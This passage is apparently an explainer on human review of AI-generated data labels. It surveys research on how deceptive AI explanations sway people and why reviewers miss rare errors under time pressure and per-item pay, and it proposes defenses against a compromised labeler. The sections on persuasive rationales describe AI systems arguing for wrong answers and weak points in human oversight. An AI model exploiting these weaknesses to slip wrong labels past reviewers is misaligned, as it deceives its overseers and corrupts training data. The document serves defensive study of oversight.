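A deceptive verdict without an explanation raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding a deceptive explanation increased these effects by another 0.32 and 0.72 points. On these figures, the verdict alone accounts for about 70% of the effect. Hiding the explanation but still showing the label would therefore remove the smaller part of the influence.

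Deceptive explanations also changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, by 0.40 points on true headlines and 0.29 on false ones. The researchers had not planned this comparison, and it may not mean that deception is inherently more persuasive. Someone who already leans towards the right answer has much more room to move when a deceptive explanation contradicts it than when an honest one confirms it.

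In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) largely avoided this problem by asking people to discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. In the first of four experiments, participants' belief started at an average of 55 on a 100-point scale. A version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards raised their belief by 13.6 points when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 points when it argued against it. The difference in size between the two effects was not significant, so deception seems to have been about as persuasive as honesty.

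In a label audit, a rationale is useful only if reviewers find good ones more convincing than bad ones. *When AI Persuades* (Fan, Zhang and Yuan, 2026) reports that when people relied mainly on the explanation, their average trust was 4.53 out of 7 for wrong answers and 4.59 for right ones.

The headline experiment found that logical invalidity could weaken a deceptive explanation. An explanation is logically invalid if its verdict would not follow even if everything in it were true. People believed invalid explanations 0.35 points less than valid ones when the headline was false, but validity made no significant difference when the headline was true.

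This helps reviewers only against arguments with faulty logic. If the rationale for labeling the wasp nest answer "safe" were that it contained no dangerous instructions, the label would follow logically. The reviewer would have to read the answer to find out that the rationale was false.

### People with money at stake

Participants in the headline experiment got the same hourly pay however accurate they were. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) instead rewarded people for correct answers on a ten-question quiz. Some worked alone, and others chatted with a person or with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which argued for the right answer on some questions and the wrong one on others.

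People working alone got 70% of the answers right. Others got 82% right when Claude argued for the right answer and 55% when it argued for the wrong one. Human persuaders, who were also paid for succeeding, lowered accuracy less, to 62%, when they argued for the wrong answer. So paying people for accuracy did not stop a deceptive model from misleading them.

These results are in one respect more encouraging than those on conspiracy theories, because quiz takers could tell good arguments from bad ones to some extent. They followed Claude 89% of the time when it was right and 46% when it was wrong. They also followed its wrong advice less as the quiz went on, by about 1.6 percentage points per question. But Claude argued for the wrong answer about half the time, and reviewers would have far fewer chances to become suspicious of a labeler that was wrong on one item in 500.

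### Would reviewers notice over time?

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) studied whether people learn to distrust a bad adviser. Psychology students answered questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with a language model. In the first four conversations, the model always argued for the right answer with some students and always for the wrong answer with others. In the fifth, it argued against each student's own answer.

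When students got no feedback on their answers, the model's earlier bad advice barely reduced its ability to persuade them. In the fifth conversation, it persuaded 90% of those it had previously advised correctly and 89% of those it had misled four times. When students learned the correct answer after every conversation, it persuaded 95% of the first group and 61% of the second.

These rates are high partly because each student had felt unsure about the last question. In a later experiment, the last question was the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence. After misleading students four times without feedback, the model still talked 48% of them out of the right answer.

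Most label reviewers are like the students without feedback, because nobody tells them which of their approvals were wrong. Test items with known answers could provide that information.

Even the students who received feedback could not tell why the model had been wrong. Those whom the model had misled every time rated accidental error and deliberate deception as almost equally likely, at 5.7 and 5.9 out of 7. A project therefore can't rely on individual reviewers to report that a labeler is compromised. Someone needs to check all the rejected labels together to see whether they favor the same company, topic or outcome.

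### Warnings, training and reasoning skill

Jones and colleagues warned participants that the adviser might be wrong and told them to think critically. Liu and colleagues warned quiz takers that the advice might not be helpful. Wrong advice still misled many people in both studies. Neither study had an unwarned group for comparison, so the warnings may have helped a little.

*Just the Facts* (2026) tests this more directly, but only with an honest AI. Telling people that the AI aimed to persuade them did not make it less effective at reducing their belief in conspiracy theories. Since its counterevidence was largely sound, people had good reason to accept it. A warning that a labeler might be deceptive could have more effect.

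There is even less evidence that training helps. Danry and colleagues suggest teaching people to recognize invalid arguments, but did not test this. The physicians in Pakistan had taken a course on language models, but flawed recommendations still influenced them.

The evidence on reasoning skill is mixed. Danry and colleagues found no sign that people were better protected if they scored higher on a test of cognitive reflection, the ability to question an intuitive first answer. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a false headline believed it more after a deceptive explanation. They may have been overconfident, or the explanation may have made them feel better informed.

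Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, ran experiments with 1,372 people who could consult a chatbot that sometimes gave wrong answers. People who scored higher on fluid intelligence and on need for cognition, a liking for effortful thinking, were less likely to adopt its answers uncritically. Bonuses and feedback on each item did not eliminate uncritical adoption.

Jones and colleagues also found that the model was slightly less successful with people who had a higher need for cognition, meaning that they enjoy thinking hard. Its success rate was 3.9 percentage points lower for people who scored one standard deviation higher on the trait. A project that hired only people with a high need for cognition would probably still need other defenses.

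How confident people are in their own answer seems to matter more. When Jones and colleagues combined their experiments, they estimated that a model arguing for a wrong answer would persuade 82% of people who were right but only 50% confident, and 60% of those who were right and 90% confident. This is another reason to expect reviewers to do better if they know the guidelines well and form an opinion before they see the labeler's argument.

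### How much of this applies to label audits?

None of these experiments tested an attack on a labeling project, so they can't show how often a compromised labeler would succeed. Reviewers have some advantages over people rating headlines, because they usually have guidelines and can often settle the question by reading the item. For example, a reviewer can see the petrol in the wasp nest answer whatever explanation comes with it, while a person shown only a headline may have no way to check it.

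This advantage is smaller when the label depends on outside facts or a complicated rule. A bad argument may still persuade people who can look things up. In the DeepMind study, the model's unintentional errors misled the workers even though they could search the web.

Reviewers also have disadvantages. A student who discusses five questions can give each one several minutes, while a reviewer may have hundreds of items to check. The main study used GPT-3, and newer models can probably write more convincing explanations.

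Some newer models may also be harder to misuse. In the conspiracy experiments, ordinary GPT-4o tried to promote the theory in 97% of conversations when instructed to, but GPT-5.2 almost always refused. Such safeguards might stop an attacker who can change only a labeler's instructions, but they offer less assurance if the attacker has changed the labeler's training.

### Defenses against a persuasive rationale

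The simplest defense is to hide the labeler's rationale from reviewers. Jones and colleagues compared the effect of a conversation to that of a bare message naming an answer as correct. Among students who were confident and right, the conversation persuaded 42% to switch to a wrong answer, and the bare message persuaded 17%. A written rationale probably falls in between, since it gives reasons but can't reply to objections.

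Hiding the rationale deprives reviewers of a useful clue when the labeler is honest. On earlier questions in the same experiment, students without feedback accepted the model's arguments 81% of the time when it was right and 48% when it was wrong. Messages without arguments persuaded them 25% of the time when the model was right and 32% when it was wrong. The case for hiding rationales is therefore strongest where a project has reason to fear deception. Such a project would do better to hide the label as well, as in blind relabeling, because the verdict alone had so much influence on headline ratings.

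If reviewers do need a rationale, a program can check its quotations. The labeler has to state where each quotation comes from. The program retrieves the passage from the source, shows it to the reviewer with the surrounding text, and flags any quotation that doesn't match.

Research by Costello and colleagues indirectly supports checking the claims in a labeler's justifications. When they instructed GPT-4o to use only accurate information, the share of clearly false claims in its arguments for conspiracy theories fell from 22.8% to 5.9%, and the arguments raised belief in the theories by 4.6 points instead of 11.9. A compromised labeler might ignore such an instruction, so its claims have to be checked by someone or something else.

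Even mostly accurate claims may mislead reviewers, judging by the remaining 4.6 points. In the wasp nest example, the answer includes both the spray and the warning about children, so a rationale that quoted them would pass the check without mentioning the petrol.

A separate system could search for what the labeler left out. It would receive the item and the guidelines, but not the label or the rationale, and return passages that support either verdict. For the wasp nest answer, it could list every instruction, including the one to light the petrol. Showing reviewers evidence without a verdict did no detectable harm in the DeepMind study, but there the labeling model itself had gathered the evidence and was not trying to deceive anyone.

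The second system also has to be free of the same compromise. Two models trained on the same corrupted data might omit the same passage, and instructions hidden in the item could affect both. A model from another developer reduces the first risk, but it would still share some of the labeler's ordinary mistakes, just as Claude Sonnet and Gemini shared some mistakes in the study of human and AI committees.

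## Why do reviewers miss more errors when errors are rare?

As an AI labeler improves, its errors become rarer, and reviewers may catch a smaller share of them. Psychologists have studied three effects that could cause this. Attention declines over a long session, people grow complacent about a system that performs steadily, and people searching for something rare are more likely to miss it. These effects are easy to confuse because they all lower the catch rate, but they need different remedies. For example, a break may help a tired reviewer, but it doesn't make errors any more common.

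### Attention over a long watch

During the Second World War, British aircrews watching radar screens for German submarines in the Bay of Biscay missed more of them as a flight went on. The psychologist Norman Mackworth reproduced the problem in the laboratory with a simulated radar display called the Clock Test. Accuracy fell by about 10% within half an hour, then more slowly over the rest of the two-hour session. In later experiments the decline was usually complete within 20 to 35 minutes, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter published by the US National Research Council.

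In many of the studies in that chapter, observers became more reluctant to report a signal, perhaps because they had learned how rare signals were, but showed no loss of sensitivity. Sensitivity seems to fall mainly in very demanding tasks, for example when signals are faint or events follow each other quickly. So some of what looks like reduced alertness may be a response to how rare signals are.

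Signals in vigilance experiments typically disappear after a moment. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that in medical screening the image stays on display until the reader moves on. A label on a reviewer's screen does too, so a reviewer whose attention lapses can read the item again. Mackworth's figures are therefore a poor guide to how many wrong labels a reviewer would miss late in a shift.

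### Complacency about a steady system

*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes an experiment in which 24 adults used a flight simulator. They tracked a target and managed fuel by hand while an automatic system monitored four gauges. Each ten-minute block contained 16 malfunctions. When the system missed one, the participant had ten seconds to notice and correct it. The researchers had told everyone that the system was not completely reliable.

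For some participants, the system always caught the same number of malfunctions, either 14 or 9 out of 16. For the others, it alternated between the two every ten minutes. Participants with the alternating system were soon catching more than 80% of the malfunctions it missed, while those with the constant system still had a low detection rate.

Participants whose system performed at a constant level did about equally badly whether it missed two malfunctions per block or seven. Rarity therefore doesn't explain their complacency, although the subgroups were small enough to hide a modest difference. They became complacent because the system's performance never changed.

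*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (1993) by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh describes two experiments. The gap in failure detection between systems with constant and variable reliability appeared after about 20 minutes. When people had only the gauges to watch, they detected failures very efficiently with either kind of system. That is encouraging for label review, though automation bias also occurs in single-task work. A reviewer who answers messages between items is more like the complacent participants, who had other tasks besides watching the gauges.

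### Rare targets

The low-prevalence effect can occur without a long shift or an automatic system. In 2005, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people search for targets in an artificial baggage-screening task. People missed 7% of targets when targets appeared in 50% of trials, and 30% when they appeared in 1% of trials, as Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota (2025) recount in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

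Professionals also miss more when what they are looking for is rare. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe) compared how expert mammographers read the same cancers in two settings. They missed 30% in the clinic, where cancer is rare, and 12% in a test session where it was common. The two settings differed in other ways, so rarity may not account for the whole gap.

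People also seem more likely to miss a target when its particular kind is rare. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes data from an airport-security game with 78 illegal items. Players spotted 92% of the targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Some of the rarest items may also have been harder to recognize. If the same happens in label review, reviewers who catch many common mistakes could still miss a dangerous kind that appears once in a thousand labels.

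### Stopping sooner and wanting more evidence

Wolfe and Van Wert (2010), in *Varying target prevalence reveals two dissociable decision criteria in visual search*, explain the effect by two decisions that a searcher makes repeatedly. The searcher looks at an object and decides whether it is the target. If it isn't, the searcher decides whether to look at another object or give up. Rarity changes both decisions:

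- People give up sooner. The time they take to answer "absent" falls as targets become rarer.
- People want more evidence before they answer "present", so they start to dismiss ambiguous objects that they would previously have reported.

In the wasp nest example, a reviewer who has just approved 200 "safe" labels might stop reading before the petrol is mentioned. Another might read about the petrol but decide it isn't quite bad enough to reject the label. Eye-tracking studies of baggage screening show both kinds of failure. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* (Donnelly, Muhl-Richardson and colleagues, 2019) explains that searchers miss some targets because they never look at them, and others despite looking straight at them.

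Making people respond more slowly did not remove the effect in the experiments that Kunar and colleagues review. More time may not help much if a reviewer has read the item but still requires too much evidence before marking the label wrong.

People might also press the usual button out of habit. If so, letting them undo an answer should help. In a 2007 experiment by Fleck and Mitroff, the effect disappeared when people could correct their last answer. But Peltier and Becker (2017), in *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, report that they and other researchers could not replicate this.

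It is partly reasonable for reviewers to want more evidence before rejecting a label when errors are rare. Suppose a missed error and a needless rejection are equally bad. If 10% of labels are wrong, correct labels outnumber wrong ones nine to one, so a reviewer should reject a label only if the evidence against it is more than nine times as likely to appear when a label is wrong as when it is correct. If 1% are wrong, the evidence must be more than 99 times as likely.

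Under the usual signal detection assumptions, a reviewer with a d′ of 1.9 who followed this rule perfectly would catch about 42% of the errors in the first case and 7% in the second. No other rule would give that reviewer higher overall accuracy, so a project that judges its reviewers by overall accuracy rewards them for letting errors through when errors are rare. If the project considers a missed error ten times as bad as a needless rejection, it should tell its reviewers so, because the required ratio at a 1% error rate then falls from 99 to about 10.

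### How much is criterion and how much is sensitivity?

In July 2026, Caruso, Fox and colleagues published *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, a meta-analysis of 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each comparison set a search with targets in 40–60% of trials against one with targets in 1–30%. The researchers expressed the differences as Hedges' g, which measures them in standard deviations:

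| | Average change when targets were rare | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Decision criterion | 1.80 stricter | 1.46 to 2.14 stricter |
| Sensitivity | 0.13 lower (not significant) | 0.37 lower to 0.11 higher |

On average, then, people became much more reluctant to report a target, but not detectably worse at telling targets from other objects. Giving up sooner should reduce sensitivity somewhat, because people see less, but any such loss was too small to show up in the average. It could still be substantial in particular tasks, since Caruso and colleagues predict that sensitivity in a new study could be anywhere from 0.92 lower to 0.66 higher.

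The criterion shift was larger when the difference in prevalence was larger. The shift did not differ significantly between novices and professionals, or between tasks with and without time limits.

The size of the shift is less certain than its direction. Smaller studies reported larger shifts, which may mean some studies with weak results went unpublished. Caruso and colleagues identified about 140 eligible comparisons but could get usable data for fewer than half. Most of the rare-target conditions had targets in 2–5% of trials, and few went below 1%, where a good AI labeler's error rate might lie.

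The effect was larger when people learned after every trial whether they had been right. The criterion shift was then 0.97 standard deviations larger than without feedback, though the confidence interval was wide (0.08 to 1.86). Searchers who get this feedback repeatedly learn that "absent" was correct, and come to expect it. Feedback summaries after each block of trials had no clear effect, but all six comparisons that tested them came from one publication.

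### When a rare category gets wider

When targets become rarer, people who get no feedback sometimes count more things as targets, not fewer. In a 2018 study by Levari and colleagues, people saw dots ranging from purple to blue and judged whether each was blue. As blue dots became rarer, people called more of the ambiguous ones blue. The same thing happened when people judged whether faces were threatening and whether research proposals were unethical.

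Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) found in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions* that feedback could reverse the way people's judgments shift when a target becomes rarer. They analyzed judgments from 51 people who classified dots both with and without feedback, while the share of blue dots dropped from 50% to 10%. After the drop, people called fewer dots blue if they received feedback and more dots blue if they didn't.

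Lyu and colleagues suggest that people keep track of whatever information they have. Without feedback, they notice that they are saying "blue" less often and compensate by saying it more. With feedback, they notice that most of their mistakes are now false alarms, so they say it less.

*The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* (Cox, 2026) reports a similar pattern in visual search. Participants looked for a letter T among Ls, and those who received feedback missed more targets when targets were rare. When targets were rare, a separate group without feedback did not reliably miss more of them but did raise more false alarms.

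Label reviewers rarely get feedback, so their catch rate may fall less than the classic experiments suggest. They might instead start rejecting borderline labels that they used to approve. The rejection rate could then stay almost the same even if the labeler improved considerably, and the team would see little sign of progress. But reviewers can still miss errors without immediate feedback, as radiologists do when they overlook a cancer and don't learn of it until later.

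### Changing what reviewers expect

If people miss rare targets because they don't expect any, researchers can try to change that expectation. Kunar and colleagues describe a study in which researchers falsely told participants that they had missed a target after 20% of their correct "absent" answers. These participants found more of the real targets but also raised more false alarms.

Kunar and colleagues tested the effect of feedback on 60 people with no medical training, who searched for cancer in mammograms, 4% of which contained one. After each block, one group read that most people missed 20% of cancers and that they were missing around 40%. This group missed fewer cancers than a group without feedback but raised more false alarms, and the groups did not differ significantly in their ability to distinguish mammograms with cancer from those without. False praise made no difference. When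 the researchers gave participants invented poor results for both misses and false alarms, false alarms rose and misses did not fall.

False feedback seems to shift people's criterion without making them better at the task. It also requires deceiving reviewers, who may stop believing accurate feedback if they find out. In another experiment, Kunar and colleagues reduced misses by emphasizing the medical importance of the search, an approach that requires no deception.

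Epping and Caplin (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, tested a way to change reviewers' expectations. In a field experiment on DiagnosUs, a platform where people label medical images, they kept the share of blasts (immature blood cells) at 20% in the unlabeled images but varied it in the images with known answers, on which people received feedback. People missed fewer blasts when the feedback images contained a balanced mix of blasts and non-blasts. They also missed fewer when they gave a probability instead of a yes or no.

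This suggests that test items can do harm if they copy the real error rate and reviewers are told the answer each time, because reviewers then learn that errors are rare. Including a higher share of errors among the test items might avoid this. Adding known targets isn't a sure remedy, however, since *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that inserted catch trials did no better than having two people screen each image.

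A project could also select people who are good at finding rare targets. Peltier and Becker gave 141 students two versions of a search task, one with targets in 10% of trials and the other with targets in 50%. Accuracy in the two versions was strongly correlated (0.67). Accuracy in the 50% version, together with working memory, attention and one personality measure, explained more than half of the differences in how well students found rare targets. If label review works similarly, a short test with many errors could help identify reviewers who will do well when errors are few.

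### A better labeler and a weaker check

Suppose a new model cuts a labeler's error rate from 10% to 1%, and the reviewers' catch rate falls from 80% to 50%. These numbers are invented, and for now let's assume that reviewers never reject a correct label. For 10,000 labels, the results would be:

| | Old labeler | New labeler |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels | 1,000 | 100 |
| Errors caught | 800 | 50 |
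| Errors missed | 200 | 50 |
| Labels reviewed per error caught | 12.5 | 200 |
| Chance that an approved label is wrong | 2.2% | 0.5% |

The project's data is better, since only 50 errors get through instead of 200. But the improvement comes from the labeler, and human review contributes less than before. Reviewers used to be five times as likely to approve a correct label as a wrong one, and are now only twice as likely. Review cut the chance of a wrong label to less than a quarter of its earlier level with the old labeler, but only halves it with the new one.

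The audit also becomes less accurate in relative terms. It gives an error rate of 8% for the old labeler, whose true rate is 10%, and 0.5% for the new one, whose true rate is 1%. If a team corrects the new figure by dividing it by 0.8, the catch rate its reviewers had on the old labeler, it gets only about 0.6%. The team therefore needs to measure the catch rate again when the labeler's error rate changes.

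If reviewers catch fewer errors only because their criterion has become stricter, they also reject fewer correct labels. With a d′ of about 1.9, reviewers who catch 80% of errors wrongly reject about 15% of correct labels, while those who catch 50% wrongly reject about 3%. But 3% of the new labeler's 9,900 correct labels is still about 300, so only one rejection in seven would be right. The raw rejection rate would be about 3.5%, more than three times the true error rate.

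Checking each rejection again would fix this but take some extra work. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on governing AI output, argues that highly accurate output can take more work to verify because people are so likely to miss its rare errors.

### From searching images to reading labels

Most of this evidence comes from people searching pictures for an object, such as a knife in a suitcase, that has a location and a recognizable shape. A label may instead be wrong because of something the answer left out or how two sentences fit together. Reviewers also have to interpret guidelines, and they can disagree with the project about what counts as an error. Label review is therefore partly a categorization task, and in such tasks people without feedback have sometimes become more willing to flag items as errors became rarer.

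The effect extends beyond pictures, as people who screen emails for attacks also do worse when attacks are rare. But these screeners usually don't have a machine's verdict and rationale in front of them. A reviewer who sees a "safe" label may approve it both because the label suggests that answer and because nearly all the previous labels were right. The search experiments can't show how these influences combine.

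*EduPanel* (2026) studied a task closer to checking machine-generated labels, but with a high error rate. Experts checked an AI judge's scores for teaching videos after researchers had deliberately made about a quarter of the scores wrong. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and objected to 10% of the correct scores. Their catch rate rose from 29% for errors of two points to 55% for errors of four points. Reviewers can therefore miss more than half of the errors even when errors are common, so rarity can't fully explain a low catch rate.

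The blood-cell experiment, by contrast, held the share of targets at 20%, and its participants labeled images themselves instead of checking a machine's labels. Neither study varied how often a machine was wrong while people reviewed its labels. A direct test would give comparable groups of reviewers the same wrong labels, mixed into batches with error rates of 20%, 5% and 1%, and compare how many each group caught. It would need large batches, since 1,000 labels with a 1% error rate contain only ten errors.

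## How do deadlines, quotas and pay per item affect reviewing?

When only one label in a hundred is wrong, careful reading rarely changes the outcome, and a project that pays per item pays nothing extra for it. Suppose the rate is 5 cents an item. Approving a label unread takes 10 seconds, checking it takes 30, and rejecting it means spending another 60 seconds on a correction form:

| What the reviewer does | Seconds per item | Items per hour | Pay per hour |
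|---|---|---|---|
| Approves unread | 10 | 360 | $18 |
| Checks, then approves | 30 | 120 | $6 |
| Checks, then rejects and fills in the form | 90 | 40 | $2 |

Reading the items cuts the reviewer's pay by two thirds. A reviewer who reads an item and finds an error has a second reason to approve it anyway, because filling in the form takes a minute, and in that time they could check two more items and earn 10 cents.

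A penalty for mistaken rejections gives reviewers another reason to approve labels they doubt. Suppose the project deducts 20 cents whenever a supervisor overturns a rejection. A reviewer who is 80% sure that a label is wrong would lose an average of 4 cents by rejecting it, which is most of what the item pays. Approving it costs the reviewer nothing unless someone checks approvals too.

Hourly pay removes most of the incentive to skip reading, but a quota can bring it back. If reviewers must finish 200 items an hour, they have 18 seconds for each. A careful reviewer who needs 30 seconds per item can check at most 120 and must approve the other 80 unread. If that reviewer catches 70% of the errors in the items they check, and errors are spread evenly, they catch at most 42% of all errors.

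Managers can also make approval the safe choice by scoring reviewers on how often they agree with the machine. If 95% of the labels are correct, a perfect reviewer scores 95%, while one who approves everything scores 100%. Scoring reviewers on overall accuracy against reference labels doesn't necessarily fix this, because one who approves everything still scores well when errors are rare.

### Ten seconds or twenty-five

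In *Deciding Fast and Slow*, Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2022) tested whether people follow an AI more when they have less time. They asked 47 crowdworkers to predict whether students would pass a class, using facts such as study hours and past failures. The workers first practiced on 15 students, chosen so that the AI was 85% accurate, and so had good reason to think it did well on them. They then judged 36 more students with the AI's prediction on screen, and had 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds for each. The researchers had reversed eight of the AI's correct predictions.

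Participants disagreed with 48% of the reversed predictions when they had 10 seconds and 67% when they had 25. The trend was barely statistically significant, and each percentage is based on 94 judgments, because each person saw only two reversed predictions at each time limit. Participants could not move on before the time ran out, so unlike reviewers paid per item, they gained nothing by hurrying.

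By subtraction, the AI also made seven mistakes of its own in the other 28 predictions. Participants disagreed with only about 10% of the 28, or roughly three each. Even if every disagreement was justified, they caught at most about 40% of the AI's own errors, and having more time made little difference.

A second experiment with 479 people suggests that time matters less than whether people see the prediction. The AI now had less information than the participants, so they had a better chance of correcting it. Here is how often they were right when the AI was wrong and had low confidence:

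| What participants had | Correct |
|---|---|
| 25 seconds, no AI prediction | 61.8% |
| 18 seconds and the prediction | 36.4% |
| 25 seconds and the prediction | 37.5% |
| 25 seconds, the prediction and a note that the AI's confidence was low | 43.8% |

Seven more seconds added about one percentage point, while hiding the prediction added 24 points. People in the third and fourth rows had only 10 seconds when the AI was confident. Overall accuracy was between 61% and 62% in every group, because the AI's correct predictions helped people about as much as its errors hurt them.

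In *Is following AI advice “anchoring bias”?*, Collins (2025) objects to calling this a bias. It was reasonable for participants to follow the AI because the researchers had told them it was 85% accurate, although its accuracy in the first experiment's test was 58%. Collins also points out that the groups that followed fewer wrong predictions followed fewer correct ones too. This is a good defense of the participants, but a project would still end up with the wrong labels. Reviewers can be in the same position if their employer gives them an outdated accuracy figure for a labeler.

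### Faster work that looks nearly as good

Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues found a larger effect in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023). In their main experiment, 316 people spent 20 minutes solving logic puzzles about which medicine to give a sick alien. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, an acceptable but inferior one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. Half the participants saw a clock counting down the session and another suggesting a 60-second limit per puzzle, which they could exceed without penalty.

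The score in this table gives one point for the best medicine and half a point for an acceptable one:

| | Poor recommendations followed | Seconds per puzzle | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, without timers | – | 86 | 0.66 |
| No AI, with timers | – | 44 | 0.51 |
| AI shown first, without timers | 41% | 76 | 0.77 |
| AI shown first, with timers | 59% | 41 | 0.74 |
| Own answer first, without timers | 36% | 79 | 0.79 |
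| Own answer first, with timers | 44% | 55 | 0.76 |

When people saw the recommendation first, the timers made them much more likely to follow a poor one, but their average score hardly fell. They also worked almost twice as fast, which by a rough calculation raised their output from 36 points an hour to 65. A manager who looked only at output and average accuracy would call the timers a success, even though people had become a weaker check on the AI.

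In an earlier experiment by Swaroop and colleagues, 159 people worked in five-minute shifts, alternately with and without timers. With timers, the share of poor recommendations they followed rose from 51% to 56%, which was not a significant increase. One reason may be that people kept up much the same pace after the timers disappeared. If reviewers do the same, relaxing a deadline may not restore careful checking straight away.

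Deadlines can reduce reliance on a machine. Swaroop and colleagues cite work by Cao and others on answer-first review, where people usually relied on the AI less when they had less time to revise their answer. Perhaps people who are short of time keep whichever answer they already have, which is their own in answer-first review and the machine's in label-visible review.

The pathology experts who estimated tumor cells made half of their estimates against a 10-second countdown. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the AI and 1 means adopting its estimate, Rosbach and colleagues found that reliance rose from 0.48 without the countdown to 0.54 with it. The number of correct judgments that wrong advice overturned was 19 out of 280 both with and without the countdown. In those cases, however, the experts' estimates were off by an average of 28 percentage points with the countdown, compared with 19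 without it. With so few cases, neither result is very secure. Rosbach and colleagues also note that pressure in a clinic usually comes from the number of cases and not from a countdown, which makes it more like a quota.

Some people hurry more than a deadline requires. In *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Haduong and Smith, 2024), 302 crowdworkers judged whether hotel reviews were genuine, saw an AI's advice and then answered again. For some reviews, they earned a 50-cent bonus only if they answered correctly within 30 seconds. They took 20 seconds on average for these and were slightly less accurate than without the limit. One participant said that under the time limit they had simply accepted whatever the AI decided.

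### Does paying for accuracy help?

The same experiment tested a financial penalty. For another set of hotel reviews, participants earned 50 cents for each correct answer and lost 80 cents for each wrong one. They spent 40% longer on their first answer than when they could only earn the bonus, and 10% longer considering the advice. But their accuracy barely changed, and in two of the three groups they became somewhat less likely to keep a correct answer when the AI contradicted it.

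The task may have been too hard for more effort to help, since people working alone can spot fake hotel reviews only about 55% of the time. *Raising the Stakes* (2025) reports a similar pattern in a different experiment, where participants with more at stake took longer to decide but tended to defer more to the AI when it was wrong. Someone who worries about making a mistake and can't judge the item may find the machine's answer reassuring.

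Rewards could also target the rare errors that reviewers tend to miss. Hadjipanayi, Ludwig and Kent (2023), in *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, tested this with pictures of household objects. Participants looked for any of three targets. Half of the displays contained one target, which was the common one 70% of the time, the middle one 20% and the rare one 10%. Correct answers within a second earned points, which served as tickets in a £25 lottery.

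In one experiment, the common target was worth 1 point, the medium-frequency target 2 and the rare target 7. The common and rare targets had the same expected value (0.7 × 1 = 0.1 × 7), so people searching purely by expected value would have found both equally well. Participants still missed the rare target more often and found it more slowly, so frequency affected their search more than reward did.

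The larger reward seemed to help, since the gap between rare and common targets was smaller than in another experiment in which every target was worth two points. But each experiment had only 36 participants, different people took part in the two, and the researchers chose to make this comparison after seeing the results. The evidence was also clearer for speed than for misses. Hadjipanayi and colleagues cite one earlier study in which higher rewards restored the detection of rare targets, and two with contradictory findings.

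Results from annotation are just as mixed. Beck and colleagues found no clear effect from the bonus in their own study. They cite one study in which performance pay increased engagement and two in which it made no difference. They also report that higher fixed pay does not consistently produce better labels.

Most of these bonuses were small compared with what a piece-rate reviewer could gain by not reading. In the example at the start, checking costs the reviewer $12 an hour. Suppose the project pays a bonus for each error caught, and a careful reviewer catches 70% of errors. If 5% of labels are wrong, that reviewer finds about four errors an hour, so the bonus has to be about $2.90 per error to make up the $12. If 1% are wrong, it has to be about $14. Someone also has to confirm each error, because a bonus for every rejection would encourage reviewers to reject correct labels.

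Paying $15 an hour with no quota might be simpler, but at 30 seconds an item, it would raise the project's cost per check from 5 cents to 12.5 cents.

### What crowdworkers stand to lose

Crowdworkers usually get a fixed fee for a batch, which works much like pay per item because finishing in half the time doubles the hourly rate. Swaroop and colleagues paid $7 for a session that typically took 37 or 38 minutes, or about $11 an hour. Participants in Rastogi and colleagues' experiments earned about $10 an hour including bonuses. Haduong and Smith guaranteed $20 an hour, and their participants averaged $33 with bonuses.

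When an employer refuses a worker's submission, the worker can lose access to future tasks as well as the fee. Rastogi and colleagues admitted only people with at least 100 accepted tasks and an approval rating of 98% or more, while Haduong and Smith required 95%. Under the stricter rule, someone with 100 accepted tasks would lose access after three refusals. If a reviewer believes that an employer will refuse work that disagrees with the machine too often, approving a doubtful label protects both their current and future income.

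Some researchers penalize crowdworkers who they believe have used language models. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed researchers who collect written answers from crowdworkers. Of the 44 who had noticed workers using language models, 39% had rejected submissions, the same share had blocked workers, and 16% had withheld payment. The researchers reported these actions themselves, and the survey did not ask the workers whether the accusations were fair. It also covered only academic projects, so it doesn't show how commercial labeling companies set quotas or treat their staff.

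No study seems to have randomly assigned reviewers of AI labels to pay per item or pay per hour and then compared how many wrong labels they approved. The closest evidence comes from the emissions experiment, where everyone got the same fee for ten tables and the fastest quarter of participants approved the most wrong figures. But they may have differed from the others in skill or interest, so this doesn't establish that the fee made them careless. Pay per item gives reviewers a reason to approve labels without reading them, but nobody has measured how many do so for that reason.

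### Reviewers who ask a chatbot

A reviewer under pressure can also save time by pasting the item into a chatbot and copying its answer. If that takes 15 seconds, the reviewer in the example earns $12 an hour, twice as much as by reading. The project's records then list a human check, although another model checked the label.

Estimates of how often crowdworkers use language models come from writing tasks. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) estimated that 33–46% of workers asked to summarize research abstracts had used a language model. They based this on the workers' keystrokes and a program trained to recognize machine-written text. Velutharambath and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which 34% of participants on the platform Prolific said they used such models for open-ended questions.

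In Velutharambath and colleagues' own survey, which ran until March 2026, 44 of 100 researchers with relevant experience had noticed the practice. That is a share of researchers, not of workers, and others may have failed to notice it. (Nine of the survey's 155 respondents admitted using generative AI to answer the survey itself.)

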